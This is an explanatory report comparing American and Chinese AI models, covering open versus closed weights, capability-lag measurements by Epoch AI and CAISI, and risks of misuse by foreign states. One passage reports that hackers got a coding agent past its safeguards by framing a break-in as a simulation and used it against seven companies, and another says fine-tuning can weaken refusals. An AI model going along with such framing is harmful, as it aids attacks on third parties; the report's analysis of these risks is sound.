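# The American lead over Chinese AI developers and the risk of misuse by foreign states

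## The companies, the models and the two questions

American companies have built the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and evaluators' estimates of how far Chinese companies trail range from near parity to about nine months. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Washington regards the lead as critical because whoever controls the most advanced systems is likely to dominate militarily, economically and technologically for years to come. A narrower claim about misuse is that a large American lead keeps AI's most dangerous abilities away from governments that would use them against others.

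### How a model reaches its users

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now. Developers produce a model as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's answers improve, and anyone with a copy of the finished file can run the model and alter it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026, has about three trillion weights.

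Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP (roughly, single additions and multiplications). Most figures are rough guesses, because few developers publish them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public table of models, puts OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an estimate it labels speculative. It puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro of April 2026 at 9.7 × 10²⁴, about a seventh as much. Training on this scale takes thousands of specialised chips, which is why American export controls target chips.

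The developer of a closed model keeps control of the weights. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), and the developer can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and change them, and the developer cannot take them back. Running the model is harder than downloading it, because a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro needs very powerful hardware, as news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes.

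Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks: refusals trained into the model, filters on its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and account bans. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Fable is available to everyone, but it blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology, which an older and weaker Claude model then answers. Mythos lacks those blocks, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. The safeguards therefore limit who can use the dangerous ability that both products have. Mediasat also reports that in August 2026 hackers got past the safeguards of the coding agent Cursor by presenting a break-in as a simulation, and used the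 agent to attack seven companies. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights has less need for such tricks, because the filters and account bans remain on the developer's servers and further training can weaken the refusals.

Distillation blurs the line between closed and open models because it lets a developer copy some of a closed model's capability without obtaining its weights. The developer sends the stronger, closed model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. AI companies everywhere do this to a limited extent, but Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese developers of bombarding their models with queries to extract advanced reasoning. DW reports that Beijing rejects the accusation as baseless.

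### The developers

Five American and five Chinese companies matter most here. They differ in what they let outsiders download.

| Developer | Country | Main models | Strongest model | Examples of published weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Closed | gpt-oss-120b |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Closed | None |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Closed | Gemma, a line of smaller models |
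| Meta | United States | Muse | Closed | The earlier Llama models |
| xAI | United States | Grok | Closed | Older Grok models |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Open-weight | R1, V4-Pro |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | Open-weight | Kimi K2.6 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | China | GLM | Open-weight | GLM-5.2 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Closed | Smaller Qwen models |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao | Closed | Smaller Seed models |

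American companies generally keep their models closed and Chinese companies generally release their weights, but there are several exceptions. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5 as a closed model. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.6 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. American companies do release the weights of some models, but these are weaker than their closed ones. Meta went further and built its reputation on the open-weight Llama series, but it did not release the weights of Muse Spark when it launched that model in April 2026.

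In August 2026, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had promised this for its top "Max" series, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. Its successor, Qwen4-Max, arrived in November as a closed model. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, earns its money from an app rather than from model downloads. Its chatbot Doubao leads Chinese AI apps in revenue, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst cited in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

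Much of this is business strategy. Closed models bring in subscriptions and usage fees. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that open models let Chinese companies "enlist the global AI community in improving and testing their models". A company that opens its weights for commercial reasons may later decide it is better business to close them, so the right-hand columns of the table could change.

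### From GPT-4 to the end of November 2026

In October 2022 the United States introduced its first export controls on advanced chips, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT later that year gave the country a clear early lead. Chow (2026) recalls in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts then thought the United States was three years or more ahead. (The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns.) GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and led the ECI for about a year. No model has held first place for as long since, whichever country its challengers came from. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

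The release of DeepSeek R1 on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025) changed opinion about China. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek published its weights. According to Chow, the estimated American lead shrank from years to months as Chinese developers improved their algorithms and pursued "fast following".

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. On 24 April DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models and let anyone download the weights.

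In July 2026, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. It rivalled Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released the month before, on key benchmarks, and DW reported that it used far less computing power and cost a fraction as much. Together with a new Alibaba model, it made the American lead seem to shrink from months to weeks, which surprised many in Washington. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, attributed most of Kimi's progress to talent, infrastructure and money rather than distillation. She was warier of distilled models' high rankings in general, and compared distillation to schools that teach pupils to pass tests.

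OpenAI responded in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and claims a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. A limited group of organisations got access before paying customers did. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash on 10 September, and within weeks Bloomberg Intelligence described the American lead on benchmark scores as the narrowest on record.

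Releases came even faster in the autumn. Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and promised to release the full weights by 4 November, as Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026) reported. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, the first of three new Gemini 4 models to 10 November, Qwen4-Max to 16 November and GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November.

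At the end of November, Claude Fable 5.2 was the leading public American model and Kimi K3.1 Pro the leading Chinese one on the Intelligence Index, which the firm Artificial Analysis bases on a wide range of benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives their scores as 65 and 47. However, OpenAI's own figures put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5% ahead of Fable 5.2 on one test of AI agents, at a twentieth of the cost. Moonshot's figures also place K3.1 Pro much closer to American models than the 18-point gap suggests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model works at a computer's command line, it scored 65.7%, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. No outsider had verified Moonshot's comparison at the launch.

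### Two questions about the lead

The American lead raises two separate questions. The first is whether the lead is real and will last, and answering it involves measurement, chips, money and talent. The second is whether the lead keeps dangerous capabilities away from states that would misuse them, which would remain open even if the lead were shown to be real and lasting.

The harm a state can do with a model depends on what that model can do, not on how far it trails the best one. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June 2026. Epoch AI scores it at 152.7 on the ECI, and scores GPT-5, a frontier model that OpenAI released in August 2025 only through its own services, at 150.0. The margins of error overlap, so the two are best regarded as level. Claude Fable 5, an American model released in the same month as GLM-5.2, scored 161.0. American companies therefore still led in June 2026,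 but anyone with the hardware could download a model about as capable as the American frontier of the previous summer.

This matters because AI abilities tend to become dangerous once they pass a threshold. OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models at the "critical" level of risk in cybersecurity and at the "high" level in biology and chemistry, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If a Chinese open-weight model reached the same levels half a year later, it would still be dangerous, even though American models would be stronger by then. A steady lead delays the spread of a capability, and how useful the delay is depends on what defenders do with it.

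Instead of relying on the second-best model, a state can open accounts with American companies under false names, have a developer distil their models, or steal the weights. A stronger American model is a more valuable target for all three methods, and the size of the lead does not by itself protect against them.

Policy debate tends to conflate the two questions. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, describes a visit to Washington during which several people called for tighter export controls and stronger measures against distillation. They argued that these would extend the American lead and put the United States in a better position to slow down, an argument that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also made. When Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. They probably couldn't have given one without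 first saying what the lead was supposed to prevent, and by what means.

### Misuse by foreign states

Misuse by foreign states covers five kinds of activity by a government or by a group working for one:

- cyberattack: breaking into other people's computer systems to spy, steal or disrupt;
- weapons development, above all biological, chemical and nuclear weapons;
- surveillance, including the tracking of a government's own citizens and of its critics abroad;
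- influence operations: covert attempts to shape opinion or elections in another country;
- military use, from the analysis of intelligence to the choice of targets and the control of weapons.

Ordinary crime is outside this scope, so the attackers who tricked Cursor would count only if a government had directed them. The word "misuse" also carries a point of view, most obviously for military use. American forces use AI too, and a foreign army that does the same may not be breaking any law. Calling this misuse reflects the view of a country that fears becoming the target.

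The five activities do not all require equally capable models. Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software probably benefits from the best model available, but writing thousands of plausible social media posts does not. A lead at the frontier can do little to limit misuse for which last year's models are good enough.

The risk of misuse also depends on which state is in question. China's government has legal power over the developers based there, and it could in principle use models that they keep closed or have not yet released. Chinese models already run widely in the country's government services. State-owned companies are also investing in developers. The carriers China Mobile and China Telecom were among DeepSeek's new investors in November 2026, in a funding round that market reports put at 105.5 billion yuan, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026). These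 shareholdings do not prove state control, and the new investors also include private firms such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

Countries such as Russia, Iran and North Korea, by contrast, have no developer of comparable rank, so what they can run on their own machines depends largely on what others publish and on the chips they can get. The model that matters to these governments is the best one they can download, whichever country it comes from. Mint notes that tracking a model's use is difficult once its weights are out. Alibaba has decided to keep Qwen4-Max closed, so an Iranian agency that wants the model must now go through Alibaba's own service, where the company can see its requests and cut them off. The Chinese government can still turn to Alibaba directly.

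## How many months behind Chinese models are

A government that downloads the best open-weight Chinese model gets abilities that American companies reached some months earlier. The capability lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of the first rival model that matches it. A score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test on the same date. In late November 2026, for example, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. That 18-point gap does not show how long ago an American model scored 47.

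Epoch AI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models, have both measured in detail how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Their estimates range from four months to about eight. They differ partly because the organisations chose different tests, but a good deal of the difference comes from how each one calculates the lag. Qian writes that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind.

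### Epoch AI's day-by-day count

Epoch AI uses the ECI, an index that combines benchmark scores through item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. A plain average of scores would mislead, because few models have been tested on the same benchmarks and an easy benchmark cannot separate two strong models. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the index estimates the ability a model needs to score 50% on each benchmark and how steeply scores on it rise with ability. A model's ECI score is the single ability level that best predicts all its results. The best score rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or slightly more than a point a month.

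To convert scores into months, Epoch AI first lists every American and Chinese model that had its country's highest score when it came out. It drops the earliest model from each country because its data start only in January 2023 and those two were probably not at the true frontier. Then, for each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and calculates how long it has been since the best American score was last at or below that level. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. The lag is the average over all these days.

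From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The maximum was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. Every model that led the index in those years was American. At the end of 2025 no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek had released four strong models between July and December, but these scored between 144.6 and 145.3, just short of o3's 146.8. Meanwhile, the best American score rose from 150.0 to 154.0.

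The table below applies the same rule to individual models. It uses Epoch AI's scores from the end of May 2026 and makes no allowance for near-ties.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First American model above that score | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, 16 April 2025 (147.3) | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (150.0) | 5.7 months |
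| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 (150.0) | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 (153.5) | 5.0 months |

GLM-5.1 scored less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5, which puts it 8.0 months behind the American frontier. If the two models are counted as equal, the frontier moved ahead of GLM-5.1 only when Gemini 3 Pro came out, and the lag drops to 4.6 months. GLM-5.1's margin of error runs from 147.6 to 157.1 points, so it is unclear which lag is right. Scores also change as new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6 points in the December edition and 146.5 in the May edition. A lag for one model on one day is therefore a rough figure, and an average over many months is more reliable.

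The lag also depends on the date. It grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then falls suddenly. The lag in a headline written in the week of a Chinese release will nearly always be smaller than in one written just before it.

### Four months or six in 2026

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons overlap heavily because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Open-weight models trailed by four months on average. The average score gap was eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

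The four-month estimate depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculated its index on many random resamples of its benchmark results, a technique called bootstrapping, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat a closed model in at least 5% of them. An open-weight model can therefore count as matching a closed model that is probably better, as long as the difference is not statistically clear. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

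Epoch AI's earlier estimate of the lag for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Compared with that estimate, the lag grew slightly in 2026, so the change from seven months to four does not show Chinese progress. The earlier open-weight figure is much lower than the seven-month Chinese figure for nearly the same years, partly because the open-weight group included Meta's Llama models, which are American.

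Epoch AI gives two reasons why its open-weight figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimize more for the public ones. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and leading American companies do not always release their best models.

### How CAISI turns test results into months

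CAISI tests the models itself. Its evaluations of three DeepSeek models in September 2025 and of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 compared scores benchmark by benchmark. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, also estimated how far the model lagged (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI's version of item response theory treats AI models as students and each benchmark task as an exam question. Every model i has an ability θᵢ and every task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

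pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures recorded from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Unlike the ECI's formula, this one has no slope parameter, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts results well.

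The fit gives equal weight to each of five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Within a domain, each benchmark counts equally. V4 Pro was tested on nine benchmarks, including three in mathematics but only one, ARC-AGI-2, in abstract reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 therefore counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined.

Two of the nine benchmarks, a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and CAISI's own PortBench, are not public. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or because the questions are scattered across the internet, which makes their models look better than they are. V4 Pro scored 46% on the puzzles and 44% on PortBench, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science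 questions, the scores were much closer, at 90% and 96%.

Finally, CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date and draws a straight trend line through each country's frontier models. It counts a model as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the lag in months.

### What a gap of 460 points means

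CAISI reports ability in points, on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap reflects a difference in the odds of success, meaning the chance of solving a task divided by the chance of failing it, so it does not mean that GPT-5.5 is 58% better.

In CAISI's formula the odds are p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. The scale makes 400 points equal to a factor of ten:

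ratio of odds = 10^(point gap / 400).

For 460 points this gives 10^1.15, or about 14. Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time. Its odds are 90 to 10, or 9. Dividing by 14 gives V4 Pro odds of about 0.64, which is a success rate of 0.64 / 1.64, or 39%. The same calculation for other tasks gives:

| GPT-5.5 solves the task | DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 87.5% |
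| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

The first row shows that V4 Pro fails one time in eight, while GPT-5.5 fails one time in a hundred. If a job consists of ten such steps, each independent of the others, and a single failure ruins it, GPT-5.5 would finish the job about 90% of the time and V4 Pro about 26%.

The factor of 14 applies to one task at a time. Scores on whole benchmarks are closer because most benchmarks contain some tasks that both models solve and some that neither can. The factor is also an average over domains, and the gap between the two models varies widely among them. In mathematics, V4 Pro scored between 96% and 97% on the three tests and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%, which left little difference to measure.

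### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months or two

CAISI found that V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performs about as well as GPT-5, a lag of about eight months. The trend lines also show an American lead of roughly eight months.

CAISI reads DeepSeek's own results as putting V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's scale, however, Opus 4.6 has 999 points, 199 more than V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about three times as good.

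Poor handling of the model probably doesn't explain the difference, since CAISI ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. But CAISI and DeepSeek used different sets of tests. CAISI says it chose its tests before seeing the results, and they include some that DeepSeek's report lacks, on which V4 Pro did worse. People could dispute whether the selection is fair. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis's index shows a steady one.

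Random error matters much less here. American models gained about 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that pace, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error equals about two weeks of progress.

### GLM-5.2: about six months

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, less than two months after V4 Pro. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, compared with about eight for V4 Pro.

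The improvement is less certain than it looks, because the eight-month and six-month figures come from different mixes of tests. CAISI left abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weak spots, out of the GLM-5.2 evaluation. On the eight benchmarks that both models took, GLM-5.2 was clearly better on only one, a set of hacking challenges. On the other seven, the models scored within about two percentage points of each other, with V4 Pro slightly ahead on PortBench. CAISI also ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

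On the ECI, GLM-5.2 is roughly level with GPT-5 and only one point below GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after GPT-5.

Like DeepSeek, Z.ai rated its model more highly than CAISI did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and the newer Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

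### Two ways to date a match

CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch AI's of four to six differ partly because they count from different dates. CAISI found that V4 Pro matches GPT-5, and it counts from the day GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI counts from the day American models moved past the matched level. For GPT-5 these dates are far apart, because no American model scored noticeably higher on the ECI until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November 2025. A model exactly as good as GPT-5 that came out on 24 April 2026 would be more than eight months behind by CAISI's count and just over five by Epoch AI's.

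The counting rule explains only part of the difference, because CAISI's trend lines smooth over such pauses and still give a lag of roughly eight months. The rest probably comes from CAISI's tests. Chinese models do much worse on some of them than on the public benchmarks their developers report.

The blogger scaling01 points out that a new Chinese model's score nearly always falls between those of two older American models. Counting back to the weaker one overstates the lag and counting back to the stronger one understates it, so scaling01 reports both figures, along with an estimate from trend lines. Kimi K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The trend lines give a lag of 6.1 months. These figures are provisional because scaling01 had to calculate Kimi K3's ECI score from early results, which gave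 155.5 with a range of 153.9 to 158.2.

Some of the figures in the press are narrower or more speculative than they appear. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI had found a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the Epoch AI analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware also cites a September 2026 estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware's own figure of nine months is not comparable to measured lags, because it is a projection of the gap that could result if American companies succeed in blocking distillation.

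### How long until today's best model has a match

All the figures so far measure the backward-looking lag, which is the age of the American capability that a Chinese model has just reached. The forward-looking lag is the time until a Chinese model matches today's best American one. It is more useful to anyone preparing for the spread of a new and dangerous ability, but harder to know because it requires a forecast.

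The backward-looking and forward-looking lags are equal only if both countries improve at the same steady pace. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic's public models gained about 18 points a year on the ECI and Moonshot's about 14. At those rates, Anthropic would have covered a gap of eight points in a little over five months, and Moonshot would need about seven. If the leader speeds up, the forward-looking lag grows, while the backward-looking one may not change. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, moved the American frontier well beyond anything Chinese developers had, but it didn't change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 was far below its level.

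The lag can be measured directly for older American models that Chinese models have since passed. A Chinese model passed GPT-4 after 14 months. On Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Kimi K2.5 passed o3 after a little over nine months, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 after a little over eight. If scaling01's provisional score is right, Kimi K3 passed Gemini 3 Pro after about eight months. These more recent lags are shorter than GPT-4's but still roughly twice the four months in Epoch AI's open-weight estimate. Anyone who takes "four months behind" to mean that a Chinese model will have a new American ability four months later is therefore likely to expect it too early.

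The lag behind Mythos Preview can still only be forecast. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and published a score only on its own version of the index, which scaling01 converts to an ECI of about 161, with a range of 158 to 166. Kimi K3 was about 5.5 points short of that in July. At Moonshot's pace, closing that gap would take nearly five months, on top of the three that had passed since the announcement. Using a more careful fit of the trend, scaling01 expects Moonshot to reach 161 on 23 December 2026, eight and a half months after the announcement, and Z.ai about a week later. The trend for Chinese frontier models as a whole is slower and reaches 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a range from just under nine months to just over 14.

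All these forecasts assume that past rates of improvement will continue. The dates for Moonshot and Z.ai are probably somewhat early, because each extrapolates from the record of a company that has recently done well. Chinese developers are more optimistic. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhipu's founder told Elon Musk in June that China would match Anthropic's best model within the year. Claude Fable 5 had come out that month, so the prediction implies a lag of less than seven months, shorter than any of the completed waits above.

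### Models that companies have not released

Every lag above is the time between two releases, but companies have their models before they release them. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, though it may not have been the same version. Counting from February would add six weeks to the forward-looking lag. The blogger also guesses that American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly, which could delay their releases by another month relative to Chinese ones.

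Restricted releases make it even harder to date the frontier. On PortBench, CAISI measured 80% for the restricted Mythos Preview and 61% for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic later released to everyone. Someone who compared Chinese models only with Anthropic's public ones would have underestimated what Anthropic could already do. But OpenAI's public model, GPT-5.5, scored 78%, almost as high as Mythos Preview.

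The relevant date depends on how a state hopes to get the ability. If it plans to download a Chinese model, the date that matters is that model's release, and American companies' unreleased models are out of its reach. If it can steal weights from an American company, the date that matters is when the company finishes training the model. Chinese developers may also hold back models. Without scores for both countries' unreleased models, outsiders cannot tell whether the lag between them is longer or shorter than the lag between public models.

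## Why some rankings show near parity

CAISI and Epoch AI put Chinese models months behind, but two widely quoted figures from 2026 put them within 3% of the American leaders. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by the Stanford University institute HAI, concludes that the performance gap between the two countries has "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, the Singapore newspaper The Straits Times reported. These rankings measure different things from CAISI's scale, so a model can trail by 3% on the rankings and by half a year on CAISI's scale.

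### Votes and question sets

Stanford HAI took its figure from Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one, which raises that model's rating. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464.

The 2.7% is the 39-point difference divided by 1,464. It means little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged but cut the gap to 1.6%. It is more useful to convert the points into votes. On the usual chess scale, the higher-rated model's expected share is

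share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400)).

By the rating formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer Opus 4.6 in about 56 of 100 comparisons, leaving ties aside. In May 2023, GPT-4 was 174 points ahead of the best open-weight model, the small Vicuna-13B, which gives GPT-4 73% of the votes. Stanford HAI expresses that lead as only 15.2%, and almost any lead looks small on such a scale.

CAISI's and Arena's scales both equate 400 points with a factor of ten, but CAISI's points measure the odds of solving a task, while Arena's measure the odds of winning a vote. Voters can reward only the differences they notice. If both models answer an ordinary question correctly, the vote depends on something else, such as clarity, though Stanford HAI used a version of the ranking that adjusts for style. Arena's ranking for AI agents differs from its text ranking. In July 2026 OpenAI ranked tenth for text,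 but its GPT-5.5 scored 8.7% above the average model as an agent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 6.6%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*.

Developers can also tune their models to Arena. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from Arena. They also warned that rankings become less reliable if companies can test variants of a model privately. Critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards, which Meta disputed.

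Bloomberg Intelligence compared models using LiveBench, which scores them on questions, puzzles and tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 points and Anthropic's best model 83.4. If the scores are percentages of correct answers, DeepSeek's model made about 14% more mistakes, which is still a small difference. Robert Lea, the analyst who wrote Bloomberg's report, called the two companies' performance comparable and expected Chinese developers to gain market share. However, only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, and Lea cautioned that such rankings shift.

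### How a small gap can hide a long lag

A test stops separating strong models once they answer nearly everything correctly. If the best score takes six months to rise from 96% to 97%, a model that scores one point lower may be six months behind.

In an extreme case from CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2, the model averaged 95.8% on four public tests (three in mathematics, plus GPQA-Diamond), and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 96.3%. An index built from these tests would put an open-weight Chinese model half a point behind one that Anthropic offered only to selected organisations. On PortBench, which is private and much harder, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

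The gap was also wide on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. In April 2026, the three strongest open-weight models scored between 34% and 36%, while GPT-5.5 scored 44%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

Training on public test questions inflates scores, which also shrinks the gaps in rankings. Developers can legitimately get a milder version of this effect by buying training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind. Nathan Lambert notes in *GLM-5.3* (2026), from his newsletter Interconnects, that many companies do this. He suspects that Z.ai cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic does, because its scores directly affect its share price.

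Developers also choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI compared the models on tests that DeepSeek's report did not include, and Opus 4.6 was well ahead on three of them:

| Test | In DeepSeek's report | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
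| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | No | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The table shows that a developer's choice of tests can make a model look level with rivals that are much stronger on other tests. It doesn't show that DeepSeek hid bad results. DeepSeek could not have reported PortBench, for example, because CAISI has not published the test. Leaks cannot fully explain the contrast, since V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which CAISI describes as public. V4 Pro's score on those challenges is an estimate from part of the test.

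American companies also publish inflated scores for their models. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 194 scores published by developers with independent results for the same model and test. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average. The difference between American and Chinese companies was not statistically significant, though the sample was small enough to miss a modest one. A five-point inflation is large compared with the gaps of about 3% reported in headlines. SPAR's own estimates of the American lead in March 2026 ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method.

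### From three points to eighteen in a month

Artificial Analysis avoids the problem of self-reported scores by running its tests itself. In the autumn of 2026, its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, went from showing near parity to showing a wide American lead in about a month. On 26 October, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth, three points behind the best American model. Two days later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index.

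| Date | Index version | Best American score | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 October | 4.3 | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 28 October | 5.0 | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| Late November | 5.0.1 | 65 | 47 | 18 |

The gap grew by 15 points. Nine came from the new version, before any new model arrived. The other six came in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored seven points more than Claude Opus 5.5, the leader in late October, and Kimi K3.1 Pro gained one. So about 60% of the widening came from the change of tests and 40% from stronger American models. The split is approximate because the published scores are rounded and Artificial Analysis regraded one of the tests in November. Tom's Hardware mentions both causes but calls the effect of the new tests slight, although it was the larger of the two.

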